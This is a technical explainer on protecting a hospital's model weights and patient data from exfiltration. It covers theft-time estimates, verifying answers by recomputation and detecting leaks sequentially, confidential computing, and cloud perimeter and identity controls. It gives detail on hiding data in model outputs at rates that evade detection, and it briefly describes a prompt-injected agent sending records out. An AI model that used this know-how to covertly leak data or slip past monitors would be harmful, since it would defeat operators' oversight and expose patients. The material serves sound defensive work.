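Limiting egress also works only if the weights are much larger than the answers. Suppose the hospital's model has 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 14 GB, and sends 20,000 answers of 2 kilobytes a day. An attacker using all 40 MB of daily output would need 350 days to extract the weights, or 22 with 16-fold compression. But if the hospital fine-tuned a public model by training a small set of additional weights, the attacker needs only those, and they might fit into a day or two of answers. The patient notes in a doctor's question fit into a single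 answer, so an egress limit gives such data almost no protection. It doesn't protect research ideas either. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can sometimes pass these on in a brief conversation.

### What compression does to the estimate

Providers already compress models by up to about four times to make them cheaper to run, but the compressed models must still answer quickly and well. A thief who can repair a damaged copy with further training on his own machines can compress the model much more.

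Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 16-bit weights. At 1.15 bits per weight, the repaired copy scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. They call this 16-fold compression, but 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14, and at that ratio the 125 days in the earlier example would become 143. At 0.58 bits per weight, or about 28-fold compression, the score fell to 48.4%. The repair used a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the original training data. A model with random weights scored 25.6% after the same training, about the same as guessing, so nearly all of the copy's ability came from the compressed weights.

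The score of a larger model, Qwen2-7B, fell further, from 70.5% to 65.5% at about 3 bits per weight and to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits. The comparison is not fair, because the researchers used only 50 million tokens to repair the larger model. They also suggest that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 could be compressed 160-fold. They based that estimate on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and did not fully evaluate the resulting model's capabilities.

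To estimate theft times, Brown and colleagues assume a model of about GPT-4's size, with 1.8 trillion weights taking up 3.6 TB. The attacker receives data through 200,000 accounts, which they take as the most he could use without obvious suspicion, and can use 10% of the output. Their formula gives the following times, with each row adding to the output in the row above:

| What each account receives per day | Full weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
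|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| Plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Adding one image a day speeds up the theft 51-fold, more than the compression does. A provider that serves only text is therefore much less exposed, and one that also serves images has good reason to keep the language model's weights away from the machines that send the images.

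The researchers also assume that the provider has a fixed chance $p$ of detecting the attack each day, so the attacker completes a theft lasting $T$ days unnoticed with probability $(1-p)^T$. With $p$ at 0.1%, a text-only theft succeeds 0.2% of the time without compression and 83% of the time with it. These probabilities depend heavily on the value of $p$, which is a guess. If $p$ were 1%, the compressed theft would succeed only 15% of the time. The chance of detection would probably also rise with the attacker's activity, but the researchers hold it fixed. And 32-fold compression exceeds the 28-fold level that lowered Qwen2-1.5B's MMLU score by eight points, so the thief might get a noticeably worse model.

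Brown and colleagues tried to make weights harder to compress, but raised the attacker's cost by only 3 to 10%. They had more success with a watermark in the weights, which records where and when a copy was in use. This could help a provider trace a theft but would not prevent one. Adding the watermark to one layer took a tenth of a second, and it survived a short run of further training, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it.

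### Recomputing answers on a trusted server

Rinberg and colleagues try to reduce $u$, the share of the output that the attacker can use. When a language model picks tokens at random, it uses a seed, a number from which software generates a fixed sequence of random-looking values. Another server with the same model, prompt, settings and seed should therefore produce the same answer. If the original server changed some tokens to carry data, the two answers will differ.

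In one scheme, a gateway between the serving machine and the users logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server takes a random sample of these records and recomputes the answers with a trusted copy of the model and its code. Recomputing an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the verifier already has the complete answer and can process all its positions at once, while the serving machine had to produce one token at a time.

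In one common sampling method, the seed determines an offset $g_i$ for each possible token. The server adds the offsets to the logits $z_i$, divided by a temperature setting $\tau$ that controls how varied the answers are, and returns the token with the highest total:

$$t^* = \arg\max_i \left(\frac{z_i}{\tau} + g_i\right).$$

In the earlier diagnosis example, the logits were 4 for pneumonia, 2 for heart failure and 1 for pulmonary embolism. At a temperature of 1, adding offsets of 0.1, 1.2 and 0.3 gives totals of 4.1, 3.2 and 1.3, so a server working correctly returns pneumonia. If the log contains "pulmonary embolism" instead, there has been an error or tampering.

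Uncompromised servers sometimes produce different outputs too. A computer rounds the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many requests the chip is handling. If heart failure's total had been 4.0999, rounding could have decided whether it came first. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times. At about 95% of the points where the answers could have diverged, they all continued with the same token. The figure was 99.8% for Llama-3.1-8B on the researchers' own system.

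The verifier therefore gives each token a score estimating the probability that an honest server with that seed would have returned it, allowing for small numerical differences. It labels a token safe if the score is above a threshold. The score is occasionally badly wrong, and about 0.1% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's honest tokens received the worst possible score. For low-scoring tokens, the verifier therefore also checks how highly the token ranks among the model's raw logits. It labels the token suspicious if it is among the top few, for example the top eight, and dangerous otherwise.

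The scores also limit how much information an answer can hide. If the verifier would accept any token in a set $A_t$ at position $t$, the attacker's choice there can carry at most $\log_2 |A_t|$ bits, so an answer whose tokens are all safe can carry at most

$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t|.$$

The attacker can send nothing at a position where only one token is acceptable. A 500-token answer with two acceptable tokens at ten positions and one everywhere else can therefore hide 10 bits. Without a check, each token could carry about 16 bits, or 8,000 for the whole answer. If the cutoff is the top eight tokens, a suspicious token can carry at most 3 bits. The bound applies to any hiding method, including unknown ones, as long as the attacker avoids tokens that would raise an alarm.

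Rinberg and colleagues tested the scheme on four open models (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B) with 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5% of the capacity remained, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. In Brown and colleagues' text-only case, reducing the usable share from 10% to 0.5% would extend the 188 days to about ten years. The tests did not cover images or speech, where the estimated thefts are much faster.

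According to the introduction, the check would extend the theft of a 1 TB model from about one day to more than 200, assuming "1000Gb" of traffic per day. "Gb" normally means gigabits, and 1,000 gigabits is only 125 GB, so the theft would take 8 days without the check and 1,600 with it. The stated times are right if the traffic is 1,000 gigabytes, and another part of the paper assumes 1 TB a day.

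The paper also gives two false-positive rates for the Qwen3-30B-A3B result. The abstract puts the rate below $10^{-2}$, or 1% of honest tokens, while the introduction gives $10^{-2}$%, which is a hundred times lower. At 1%, almost every honest 500-token answer would contain at least one wrongly flagged token, compared with about 5% of answers at 0.01%. If a single flagged token triggered an alarm, either rate would cause constant alarms at a busy endpoint. Rinberg and colleagues leave each provider to decide how to combine the scores.

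### False alarms and slow leaks

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the simplest rule, their own choice, which raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. They used four open models and simulated streams of 250 answers each. The rule raised a false alarm on 98 to 100% of the honest streams.

Their own method accumulates evidence across answers by looking for those with a wrong token at a position where the recomputation had a clear winner, since rounding rarely causes such errors. Simply counting wrong tokens is of little use, because between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one, depending on the model.

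The evidence starts at 1, each answer multiplies it by some factor, and the monitor raises an alarm if it reaches 200. Suppose 10% of honest answers contain such an error. The monitor might multiply the evidence by 5.5 when an answer contains one and by 0.5 when it does not. For honest traffic the average factor is $0.1 \times 5.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 1$, so the evidence does not grow on average. If an attack raises the share of such answers to 50%, the average factor is 3, and the evidence will typically pass 200 after about 11 answers. Honest traffic has at most a 0.5% chance of reaching 200, however long the monitoring continues. Another 0.5% allows for error in measuring the honest rate, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. This guarantee applies only while the prompts, model and serving software stay similar to those used in the calibration, so a provider that changes its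 software may have to calibrate again.

The method raised no false alarms in the tests. It detected every stream from an attacker who did not know the seeds, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seeds could imitate ordinary rounding differences more closely. The method still detected every such stream on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 hidden bits per token. It detected none on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.030, because honest servers running that model disagree more often at positions with a clear winner. The streams ended after 250 answers, so longer monitoring might have detected some of the leaks it missed.

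At 0.030 bits per token, a server that sends 100 GB of text a day would take almost 30 years to leak 1 TB of weights, or just under two years with 16-fold compression (assuming about four bytes of text per token). But a 128-bit encryption key would take only about 4,200 tokens, or perhaps 15 answers. Rinberg and colleagues point out that an attacker who has copied an encrypted backup of the weights from another system needs only the key. A provider should therefore keep such keys off its serving machines.

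### What the check has to trust

The bound on hidden information holds only if the verification server runs uncompromised code and the log records every answer exactly as sent. The attacker must not be able to alter the log or predict which answers the verifier will sample. Every outgoing answer must belong to a real request, and the attacker must have no other channel for getting data out, such as the timing of responses or physical access to the machines. The hospital's serving container could not keep the log because the attacker controls the container, so the hospital would need a separate gateway to keep it.

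Rinberg and colleagues are inconsistent about the seeds. Their main threat model lets an outside attacker choose the seeds for his own queries, but their appendix requires that he can neither choose nor influence them. Someone who controls the randomness can send signals in answers that pass every check, so the provider should follow the stricter condition and generate the seeds in a system that neither the users nor the serving machine can influence.

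The verification server is also a target, since it holds a copy of the weights. But it needs to send out little more than its verdicts, so its egress limit can be extremely low. It can also run slower and simpler software than the serving machine, which makes it easier to secure. The server does not need to recheck every answer. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. Proving an attack would take more samples, because one odd answer could result from a fault. A provider willing to accept some delay could instead check every answer before releasing it and regenerate any that fail.

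### Confidential computing

Rinberg and colleagues suggest running the verifier in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor. Such environments are the basis of confidential computing, in which hardware prevents the operating system, other software on the machine and the cloud provider's administrators from reading a program's memory. The hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running in the protected area. A model's owner can keep the weights encrypted and release the key only after checking the attestation.

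Confidential computing can protect the weights from an intruder who controls the host machine but not the program that runs the model. An attacker whose code is inside that program can read the weights once the program decrypts them. An attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is free of flaws or hidden code, so a hospital that approved a malicious model package would still release the key to it. Confidential computing also does not limit what an approved program puts into its answers.

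Thiergart and colleagues also identify gaps in current hardware. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on a trusted execution environment in the server's main processor, so a weakness there could expose the weights on the accelerator (the chip that runs the model). Current accelerators also cannot stop an attacker from combining individually authorised operations into a sequence that leaks data.

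Commercial vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against, so a customer cannot rely on their guarantees against a data-centre employee who opens the server and attaches equipment to it. For the highest security level, the draft would require accelerators that control access to their own memory, encrypt the links between chips, and resist tampering wherever they hold unencrypted data. It warns that such features take years to develop.

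## How identity rules, private endpoints and service perimeters decide on a request

A hospital that rents its endpoint cannot redesign the provider's hardware, but it can decide who may call the model, over which network, and what the serving machine may connect to. On Google Cloud, a prediction request can face three separate decisions. IAM checks the caller's permissions. The network determines whether the request has a route to the endpoint. A service perimeter, which Google offers under the name VPC Service Controls, checks where the request comes from and which resources it would connect. (A VPC, or virtual private cloud, is a customer's own private network inside the provider's.)

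Suppose the records application runs on a virtual machine in one of the hospital's projects, the records project. The endpoint, the weight files and the discharge letters are in another, the model project.

### The caller's permission

The application needs the `aiplatform.endpoints.predict` permission. The ready-made Vertex AI User role includes it, according to *Architecting and testing Vertex AI prediction endpoints*. That role also lets its holder create endpoints, according to Google Cloud's *Use dedicated private endpoints based on Private Service Connect for online inference*, so someone who stole the application's token could do that as well as request summaries. A custom role with only the predict permission is safer.

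Unless the hospital adds conditions, IAM makes the same decision wherever the request comes from. A stolen token works on the thief's own laptop until it expires, by default after an hour. A stolen service account key is worse because the thief can use it to obtain new tokens. IAM also does little to stop an insider who is allowed to read the weight files from copying them to a bucket he owns, because he has permission to write there.

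### The private route

Agent Platform's public hostname resolves to publicly routable addresses. The hospital can also use Private Service Connect to give the service an address inside the hospital's network, such as 10.0.0.100, the example in Google Cloud's *About accessing the Vertex AI API*. Callers in another company's cloud can use a private route too. Google Cloud's *Allow multicloud access to protected resources from private endpoint* describes a notebook on Amazon's cloud that calls a Gemini model through an encrypted tunnel to a private address.

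Adding the private address does not disable the public one. Google Cloud states that its private-access features "don't eliminate public internet accessibility" for the platform's interfaces, and that customers need a service perimeter to restrict it. Even if the hospital sent all its traffic privately, a thief at home could still try a stolen token on the public hostname.

A private endpoint for one model goes further, because the deployed model itself has no public address. Agent Platform has four types of endpoint, which Google Cloud compares:

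| Endpoint type | Route | Works with a service perimeter | Encryption on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared public | Internet, on shared networking | Yes | Yes |
| Dedicated public | Internet, on separate networking | No | Yes |
| Dedicated private | Private Service Connect | Yes | Optional |
| Private by peering | A direct link between the two networks | Yes | No |

Google recommends dedicated endpoints, but only the private kind works with a perimeter.

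To set up a dedicated private endpoint, the hospital first lists the projects that may send requests to it. The hospital cannot edit this list later. When it deploys the model, the platform creates a service attachment, which is the provider's end of the connection. A network administrator then reserves an internal address and creates a forwarding rule from that address to the attachment. The records application sends its requests to the internal address, and a request from an unlisted project fails.

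The peered type needs more care because the endpoint will be public if the person creating it forgets to specify a network, according to Google Cloud's *Use private services access endpoints for online inference*. The sample request in those instructions has no token, whereas the forum guide includes one and lists permission to predict as a requirement. A hospital should therefore send a test request without a token. If the endpoint returns a prediction, any machine that can reach it can query the model.

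Even a correctly built private endpoint protects only the requests that go to it. Administrators create endpoints and deploy models through Agent Platform's general interface, which is still reachable from the internet. A thief with an administrator's token could deploy the same model to a second, public endpoint and query it there.

### What the perimeter checks

The hospital creates a perimeter by listing the projects or networks inside it and the Google services it wants to protect, called restricted services. Once the restricted services include Agent Platform, the perimeter blocks all public internet access to the hospital's part of the service. Staff who use Google's web console from their desks also lose access until the hospital adds an exception for them.

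Google recommends restricting every service a perimeter supports. If the hospital restricted only Agent Platform, a thief could no longer request predictions from home, but with the right token he could still download the weight files from Cloud Storage.

The perimeter must also include the network that the callers use. Large organisations often keep a shared network in a separate project from the machines that use it. If the hospital puts only the model and records projects inside the perimeter, the application's requests appear to come from outside, because the project that owns the network is outside.

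The perimeter doesn't block requests between resources inside it, but those requests still need IAM permissions. Google Cloud describes the two controls as independent, so one can still protect data when someone misconfigures the other. If an engineer accidentally made the letters' bucket readable by everyone on the internet, IAM would accept a stranger's request for a letter, but the perimeter would deny it because it came from outside.

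### Ingress and egress

Ingress and egress rules allow exceptions to a service perimeter. Google Cloud's *Ingress and egress rules* defines both terms by the direction of the request, even when the data moves the other way. For example, a person outside the perimeter who downloads a letter from inside it makes an ingress request, although the letter leaves.

Let $P$ be everything inside the perimeter, $c$ the client that makes the request, and $R$ the set of resources the request involves. The request needs an ingress rule if

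$$c \notin P \quad\text{and}\quad R \cap P \neq \varnothing,$$

which means that the client is outside and at least one resource is inside. It needs an egress rule if

$$R \not\subseteq P \quad\text{and}\quad (c \in P \ \text{ or } \ R \cap P \neq \varnothing),$$

which means that at least one resource is outside and either the client or another resource is inside. Some requests meet both conditions.

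| Request | Rule needed |
|---|---|
| The records application, inside, asks for a summary | None |
| A partner clinic, outside, asks for a summary | Ingress |
| A laptop outside downloads the weight files | Ingress |
| A program inside reads a public dataset in an outside bucket | Egress |
| A program inside copies the weights to an outside bucket | Egress |
| A laptop outside orders a copy from the hospital's bucket to an outside one | Ingress and egress |

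In the last case, the weights would go straight from one bucket to the other without passing through the laptop, and a firewall monitoring the hospital's network would not detect the transfer. Bhangale, a product manager at Google, describes a similar theft in *Securing agentic AI with perimeter guardrails* (2026), in which an attacker gets an authorised program to copy a database table to an outside project. A firewall cannot distinguish the command from ordinary encrypted traffic to Google's database service, and IAM accepts the program's account. The perimeter denies the copy because the destination project is outside it.

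If a research institute has its own perimeter, both organisations must allow an exchange. For a hospital program to copy files between their buckets in either direction, the hospital needs an egress rule for the institute's bucket, and the institute needs an egress rule for the hospital's bucket and an ingress rule for the hospital's program.

### Writing an exception

An ingress rule often refers to an access level, a named set of conditions such as a range of internet addresses, a type of device, a country or a user. Here is a rule that would let a partner clinic use the hospital's model:

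```yaml
- ingressFrom:
    identities:
    - serviceAccount:referrals@clinic-app.iam.gserviceaccount.com
    sources:
    - accessLevel: accessPolicies/111/accessLevels/clinic_network
  ingressTo:
    operations:
    - serviceName: aiplatform.googleapis.com
      methodSelectors:
      - method: "*"
    resources:
    - projects/123456
```

The request must come from this one service account and from an address that meets the `clinic_network` conditions, and it must go to Agent Platform in the model project. If someone steals the clinic's token and uses it at home, the account matches but the address does not, so the perimeter denies the request. If there are several ingress rules, a request needs to satisfy only one of them, so a loose rule can let in requests that a strict one would not.

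The asterisk covers every kind of Agent Platform request, including those that change or export a model, so IAM still has to limit the clinic to predictions. The hospital could also write that limit into the perimeter rule by naming a suitable IAM role instead of a list of methods. Google introduced support for IAM roles in these rules as a preview in March 2025 and made it generally available on 30 April 2026, according to Google Cloud's *VPC Service Controls release notes* (2026).

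Some of the broader options are easy to misread. `ANY_SERVICE_ACCOUNT` covers service accounts from every organisation, including an attacker's. `ANY_IDENTITY` also covers requests with no login, which leaves IAM to reject them. In an egress rule, the hospital can list the projects or access levels from which requests may leave, but the list has no effect unless the hospital also enables the `sourceRestriction` setting.

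Access levels can also separate parts of a private network. Google Cloud's *Allow access to protected resources from private endpoint* describes one network whose subnets (address ranges) serve three projects in a high-trust and a low-trust perimeter. An access level identifies each subnet, and the rules determine which perimeter that subnet may reach. A hospital could use this design to let machines on the wards query the model while refusing requests from visitor-services machines on the same network.

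### The restricted address range

A perimeter can deny requests only to services it supports. It does not support some Google services, including the consumer versions of Gmail and Drive. Malicious code on one of the hospital's machines could try to send patient notes through those services instead.

The hospital can close this route with the restricted address range, 199.36.153.4/30, which contains the four addresses ending in .4 to .7. Google does not announce these addresses to the internet, and they lead only to services that a perimeter can protect. The hospital sets its name server, which translates hostnames into addresses, to return one of the four when a program looks up a Google service, so the traffic stays on a private route. The hospital must also block the machine's ordinary internet access, or the code could use a public address instead.

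Google also has a wider private range that gives access to unsupported services. Google Cloud's *Dry run mode for service perimeters* recommends the wider range to customers who are unsure whether the restricted range supports everything they use, but warns that malware could then send data out through services such as Gmail. Since 6 August 2026, customers on the wider range have been able to list which Google services their networks may reach, including unsupported ones.

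A related setting, VPC accessible services, limits which services machines inside the perimeter can call. The hospital might let the records application's network reach only Agent Platform. The list of accessible services is separate from the list of restricted services, and by default it allows all services. Google Cloud's *Service perimeter details and configuration* describes both lists.

### Testing a perimeter before enforcing it

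A new perimeter can easily block something the hospital needs, such as a contractor's nightly backup that nobody remembered. In dry-run mode, Google logs the requests the perimeter would deny but lets them through. The hospital can read the log, write rules to allow the legitimate requests, and repeat this until the log shows only unwanted ones. Then it switches to enforced mode.

When the hospital tests a change to an existing perimeter, however, Google applies the enforced rules first and then evaluates the proposed ones. It records a dry-run violation only when the enforced rules would allow the request and the proposed rules would deny it. If the hospital plans to loosen a rule, the dry-run log therefore does not show which extra requests the new rule would allow.

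Access levels have no dry-run version, so to test a narrower address range for the clinic, the hospital has to create a second access level and refer to it in the dry-run rules. The hospital cannot use dry-run mode to test a move to the restricted address range, so before moving it should check that the range supports all the services it uses.

### Rules for AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which actions to take. If the hospital's agent reads a letter containing hidden instructions, it might follow them and try to send records to an outsider. The agent's credentials would still be valid, so IAM would allow any action within the agent's permissions.

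Google added support for agent identities in ingress and egress rules as a preview on 16 March 2026 and made it generally available on 29 June. According to Google Cloud's *Supported identities*, a rule can apply to one agent, to all agents in a trust domain (a group of identities under a common authority), or to agents in the domain with a particular attribute. The hospital could give its referral agent an egress rule for a partner's bucket without giving the discharge-summary agent the same access. If the referral agent misbehaves, the hospital can remove its rule without affecting the other agent.

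Rules can also depend on how an agent makes a request. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for calling tools such as a database search. According to Google Cloud's *Control MCP use in a VPC Service Controls perimeter*, conditions can cover whether a call uses MCP, whether its tool is read-only, and which client makes it. One of its examples allows only read-only calls from a company's own address range. This stops an outside agent from altering the hospital's records, but a data thief only needs to read them, so the address condition matters more for exfiltration.

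Bhangale also lists conditions on a tool's name and method that the configuration guide does not include, and uses different names from the guide for some attributes. A hospital should test such a rule before relying on it. According to the guide, these controls do not cover MCP servers outside Google Cloud.

### Connections that the container opens

The serving container can open outbound connections. By default, Google's managed environment gives it internet access, and its traffic bypasses the hospital's firewall. A private endpoint keeps outsiders from calling the model, but malicious code in the container could still upload the weights to an outsider's server.

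The forwarding rule of a dedicated private endpoint carries requests only toward the container, so the container cannot use it to reach the hospital's systems, such as a drug-interaction database on the hospital's private network.

Putting the project inside a perimeter blocks the managed environment's default internet access. The hospital has to do this before it creates the endpoint, because Google does not support deploying a model to an endpoint that is older than the project's membership. If the container really needs an outside service, the hospital can route its traffic through a machine of its own:

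1. The hospital sets up a proxy, a server that makes connections on behalf of others, on a private address inside the perimeter.
2. It adds a gateway through which the proxy can reach the internet.
3. It enters the proxy's address in the container's settings.

The hospital can then configure the proxy to allow only the drug-safety service it needs and to log every connection.

For services connected by peering, the hospital must also enable VPC Service Controls for the peering connection. The provider-side network has a default route, which sends traffic to the internet when no other route covers its destination address. Enabling the controls removes that route and directs Google hostnames to the restricted range.

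These blocks can break ordinary software. For example, a training pipeline that downloads Python packages from the public index when it starts will fail with a timeout. The hospital can build the packages into the container image or keep copies in its own registry. According to Google Cloud's *Use Private Service Connect interface for Vertex AI Training*, requests from training jobs to Google services also do not carry the identity of the hospital's network, so a service that accepts only internal traffic may refuse them.

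The perimeter's effect on internet traffic depends on who runs the machine. Google Cloud says in its general overview that a perimeter does not block third-party services on the internet. That applies to the hospital's own virtual machines, where the perimeter controls calls to Google services and the hospital needs a firewall for everything else. On Agent Platform's managed machines, the perimeter also removes the default internet access. In one of Bhangale's examples, a perimeter stops a hijacked agent from sending data to an outside web address. That should work if the agent runs on a managed machine, but an agent on the hospital's own machine could still send the data if the firewall allowed the connection.

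### The equivalents on AWS

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has no single product that does everything Google's perimeter does, so customers assemble a similar boundary from access policies and network settings. The two most relevant services are SageMaker, which can run a customer's own model container, and Bedrock, which mainly offers models that AWS hosts. For both, the caller normally signs a request with its credentials, and IAM checks whether the caller may use that endpoint or model.

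For a private route, the hospital creates an interface endpoint, which gives SageMaker or Bedrock a private address in the hospital's network. As on Google Cloud, the public address continues to work. The hospital can forbid its use with a condition on the request's source:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "sagemaker:InvokeEndpoint",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEquals": {
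      "aws:SourceVpce": "vpce-0123456789abcdef0"
    }
  }
}
```

`aws:SourceVpce` identifies the interface endpoint through which the request arrived. A request over the public internet has no such value, which AWS treats as not equal, so the denial applies. In AWS, a denial overrides any permission for the same action, so a thief who uses the records application's credentials at home gets no prediction. The `aws:SourceVpc` condition checks for a whole network instead of one interface endpoint.

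An endpoint policy on the interface endpoint can also restrict which callers, actions and resources may use the private route. The default policy allows everything. A stricter one can stop malware on a hospital machine from using credentials for the attacker's own AWS account to send patient notes to a model there. The hospital's policies for its own accounts do not govern the attacker's identity, but an endpoint policy that permits only the hospital's model would block the request. This works only if the malware has no other route to the internet.

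A hospital with many AWS accounts can set limits for all of them at once. Service control policies limit what identities in its member accounts may do. Resource control policies limit what anyone, including outsiders, may do with its resources. They cover only some services, including S3, where the hospital would probably store its letters and weight files. Neither type of policy grants permission. By adding conditions on organisation membership, the hospital can block outside identities from using its buckets and block its own identities from using outside resources.

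Together, these policies come closest to Google's perimeter, but they are part of IAM's permission system. The hospital has to write the boundary itself and make exceptions for AWS services that act on its behalf. A central team can control the organisation-wide policies, so an engineer's mistake in one account does not remove the boundary.

SageMaker containers have internet access by default. If the hospital attaches the model to its own network, the container's traffic follows that network's routes and firewall rules. A stricter setting, network isolation, blocks all outbound network calls from the container, even to AWS's own storage, and withholds AWS credentials from it. The model can still work because SageMaker itself loads the weights and passes requests and answers in and out.

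Malicious code in an isolated container can read the weights and the doctors' questions but can get them out only by putting them in the answers. Isolation also prevents the container from consulting any outside source while it runs, including the drug-interaction database. Customers who use a hosted model on Bedrock do not supply a serving container, so they have no equivalent setting.

### The equivalents on Azure

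An application can call a managed online endpoint in Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's service for training and running models, with a key or with a token from Microsoft Entra, Azure's identity system. A key works for anyone who has it, but with a token, Azure checks whether the identity has permission to request predictions. A hospital that wants to trace and limit each application should use Entra tokens, since a shared key does not distinguish between applications.

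To restrict a prediction endpoint to the private route, the hospital first creates a private endpoint for its Azure Machine Learning workspace, which contains its models and prediction endpoints. Callers can still use the public route until the hospital also disables public network access on the prediction endpoint, which Azure leaves enabled by default. The prediction endpoint then accepts requests only through the workspace's private endpoint.

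Outbound traffic depends on the workspace's managed virtual network, which Microsoft runs around the machines that serve the models. In one mode, these machines can reach the whole internet, and in another they can reach only the destinations that the hospital approves and those that the service requires. The hospital can approve a domain name, a service tag (a group of addresses that Microsoft maintains for one of its services), or a specific Azure resource reached through a private endpoint. If the hospital approves domain names, Azure adds a firewall to the managed network and charges for it. On Google Cloud, the hospital would have to run its own proxy instead.

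Azure's network security perimeter puts a boundary around supported resources such as storage accounts and key vaults (stores for passwords and encryption keys). Resources inside can communicate with one another, and the perimeter blocks public traffic across the boundary unless a rule allows it. Inbound rules can admit ranges of internet addresses or particular Azure subscriptions (accounts that group a customer's resources). Outbound rules list permitted domain names. The hospital would most obviously use the perimeter to protect the storage account that holds the letters and weight files.

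A resource newly added to the perimeter can start in a transition mode. If the perimeter's rules would not allow a request, Azure falls back on the resource's existing firewall settings and logs what happened. Google's dry-run mode serves much the same purpose. In enforced mode, only the perimeter's rules apply to public traffic.

Azure does not apply these perimeter rules to traffic that arrives through a private endpoint. A program on the hospital's network that reaches the storage account through a private endpoint is therefore subject to the identity check and the network's own rules, but not to a perimeter check. Google Cloud's perimeter does check requests that arrive over a private route.

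### The three clouds compared

With default settings, a customer's own model on any of these platforms accepts requests over the internet from callers with valid credentials, and its container can open connections to the internet. On AWS and Azure, the customer has to restrict inbound requests and outbound connections separately. On Google Cloud, a perimeter can restrict both, although peered services need the extra step.

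| Cloud | What limits callers | What limits the container's outbound traffic | What is off by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | IAM permissions, the project list on a dedicated private endpoint, and the perimeter's access levels and ingress rules | The perimeter, which blocks default internet access; approved traffic goes through the customer's proxy | Private endpoints and the perimeter |
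| AWS | IAM permissions, source-network conditions, endpoint policies and organisation-wide policies | The customer's network rules if the model is attached to its network, or SageMaker's network isolation | Interface endpoints, source-network conditions, strict endpoint policies and network isolation |
| Azure | A key or Entra permissions, and a private endpoint with public access disabled; a network security perimeter for supported resources | The managed network, if the customer allows only approved destinations | Private endpoints, the block on public access, the approved-destinations mode and the network security perimeter |

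## What identity and network controls stop, and what passes both

Suppose the hospital has deployed its discharge-letter model on a private endpoint and put the model project and the records project inside one perimeter that restricts every supported service. Each request below is an attempt to get something out, and often some of the three controls would allow it while others would block it.

### Four requests against the hospital's endpoint

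A thief finds a key for the records application's service account in a public code repository and uses it from his flat. IAM accepts the tokens he gets with it because the key is valid. A private endpoint stops him from querying the deployed model, but he can still use Google's general interface to do anything else the account is permitted to do.

The perimeter denies all of these requests because the thief is outside and the resources are inside. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group run by the non-profit MITRE, rates perimeters as "significant" protection against the abuse of valid accounts. But if the thief installs malware on a hospital machine inside the perimeter and uses the key there, the perimeter treats his requests like the application's own.

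Next, an engineer who maintains the model tries to copy the weight files to a bucket in his personal cloud project. IAM allows the copy because he has permission to read the files and owns the destination. The private endpoint has no effect because the request goes to Cloud Storage. The perimeter blocks the copy because the destination is outside it, and Google Cloud gives this kind of copy command as an example of what a perimeter prevents.

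The engineer can also download the files to a virtual machine inside the perimeter, which his job may require anyway, and upload them from there to a file-sharing site that Google does not run. The perimeter does not check that upload, which is why the Center for Threat-Informed Defense rates perimeters only "partial" against exfiltration over web services. The hospital needs a firewall to block the upload.

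A billing clerk works at a machine on the right network but has no permission to request predictions. The perimeter lets her request through because she and the model are both inside it. If she calls Google's general interface, IAM denies the request. The address of every such request includes a project, and according to Google Cloud, the platform checks the caller's permissions for that project.

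Whether she needs a token to call a private endpoint directly may depend on the endpoint's type. *The nuts and bolts of VertexAI* (2024) describes a test in which a virtual machine on the customer's network sent a peered private endpoint a request with no token and got a prediction. It concludes that anyone with access to the network can use the endpoint. *Architecting and testing Vertex AI prediction endpoints* says callers need permission, but its sample request includes a token and would succeed even if the server ignored tokens. The test without a token is better evidence, although Google may have changed the service since March 2024.

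According to Google Cloud, dedicated private endpoints accept both encrypted and unencrypted requests, on separate ports, and some of the sample code turns off server certificate checks. If the records application sends its token unencrypted, a clerk who can intercept traffic on the hospital's network could copy the token and send requests that IAM would attribute to the application.

The last request comes from the records application itself, after an attacker has taken control of it. The application signs in with its own account from its usual machine and sends a million queries that each look like a doctor's. IAM checks each query separately and allows them all. The application can reach the private endpoint, as it should, and no request crosses the perimeter.

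The platform's quota hardly slows exfiltration. Google Cloud allows 30,000 queries a minute on a shared public endpoint, so a million queries take about 33 minutes. The other types of endpoint have no such quota, so if a hospital moves from a shared public endpoint to a private one, only the speed of its serving machines limits how fast a caller can query the model.

| Request | IAM | Private endpoint alone | Perimeter |
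|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen key from the internet | Allows | Blocks direct queries to the model, but not requests to Google's general interface or to storage | Denies |
| An insider copies model files to an outside bucket | Allows | Has no effect, because the request goes to storage | Denies |
| An employee on the right network has no permission | Denies | Connects her, and a peered endpoint may answer without checking permissions | Allows |
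| An authorised program sends a million ordinary queries | Allows | Allows | Allows |

The million queries pass because all three controls check who is calling, from where, and which resource they are requesting, but not what the answer contains or what the caller will do with it.

### What "can't leave" means

Google Cloud's list of artefacts that "can't leave" a perimeter protecting Agent Platform includes training data for custom models, models the customer created, requests for online inferences and results from batch inference. The list covers both the hospital's letters and its weights, but the million queries could still extract sentences from the letters, or enough answers to train a copy of the model.

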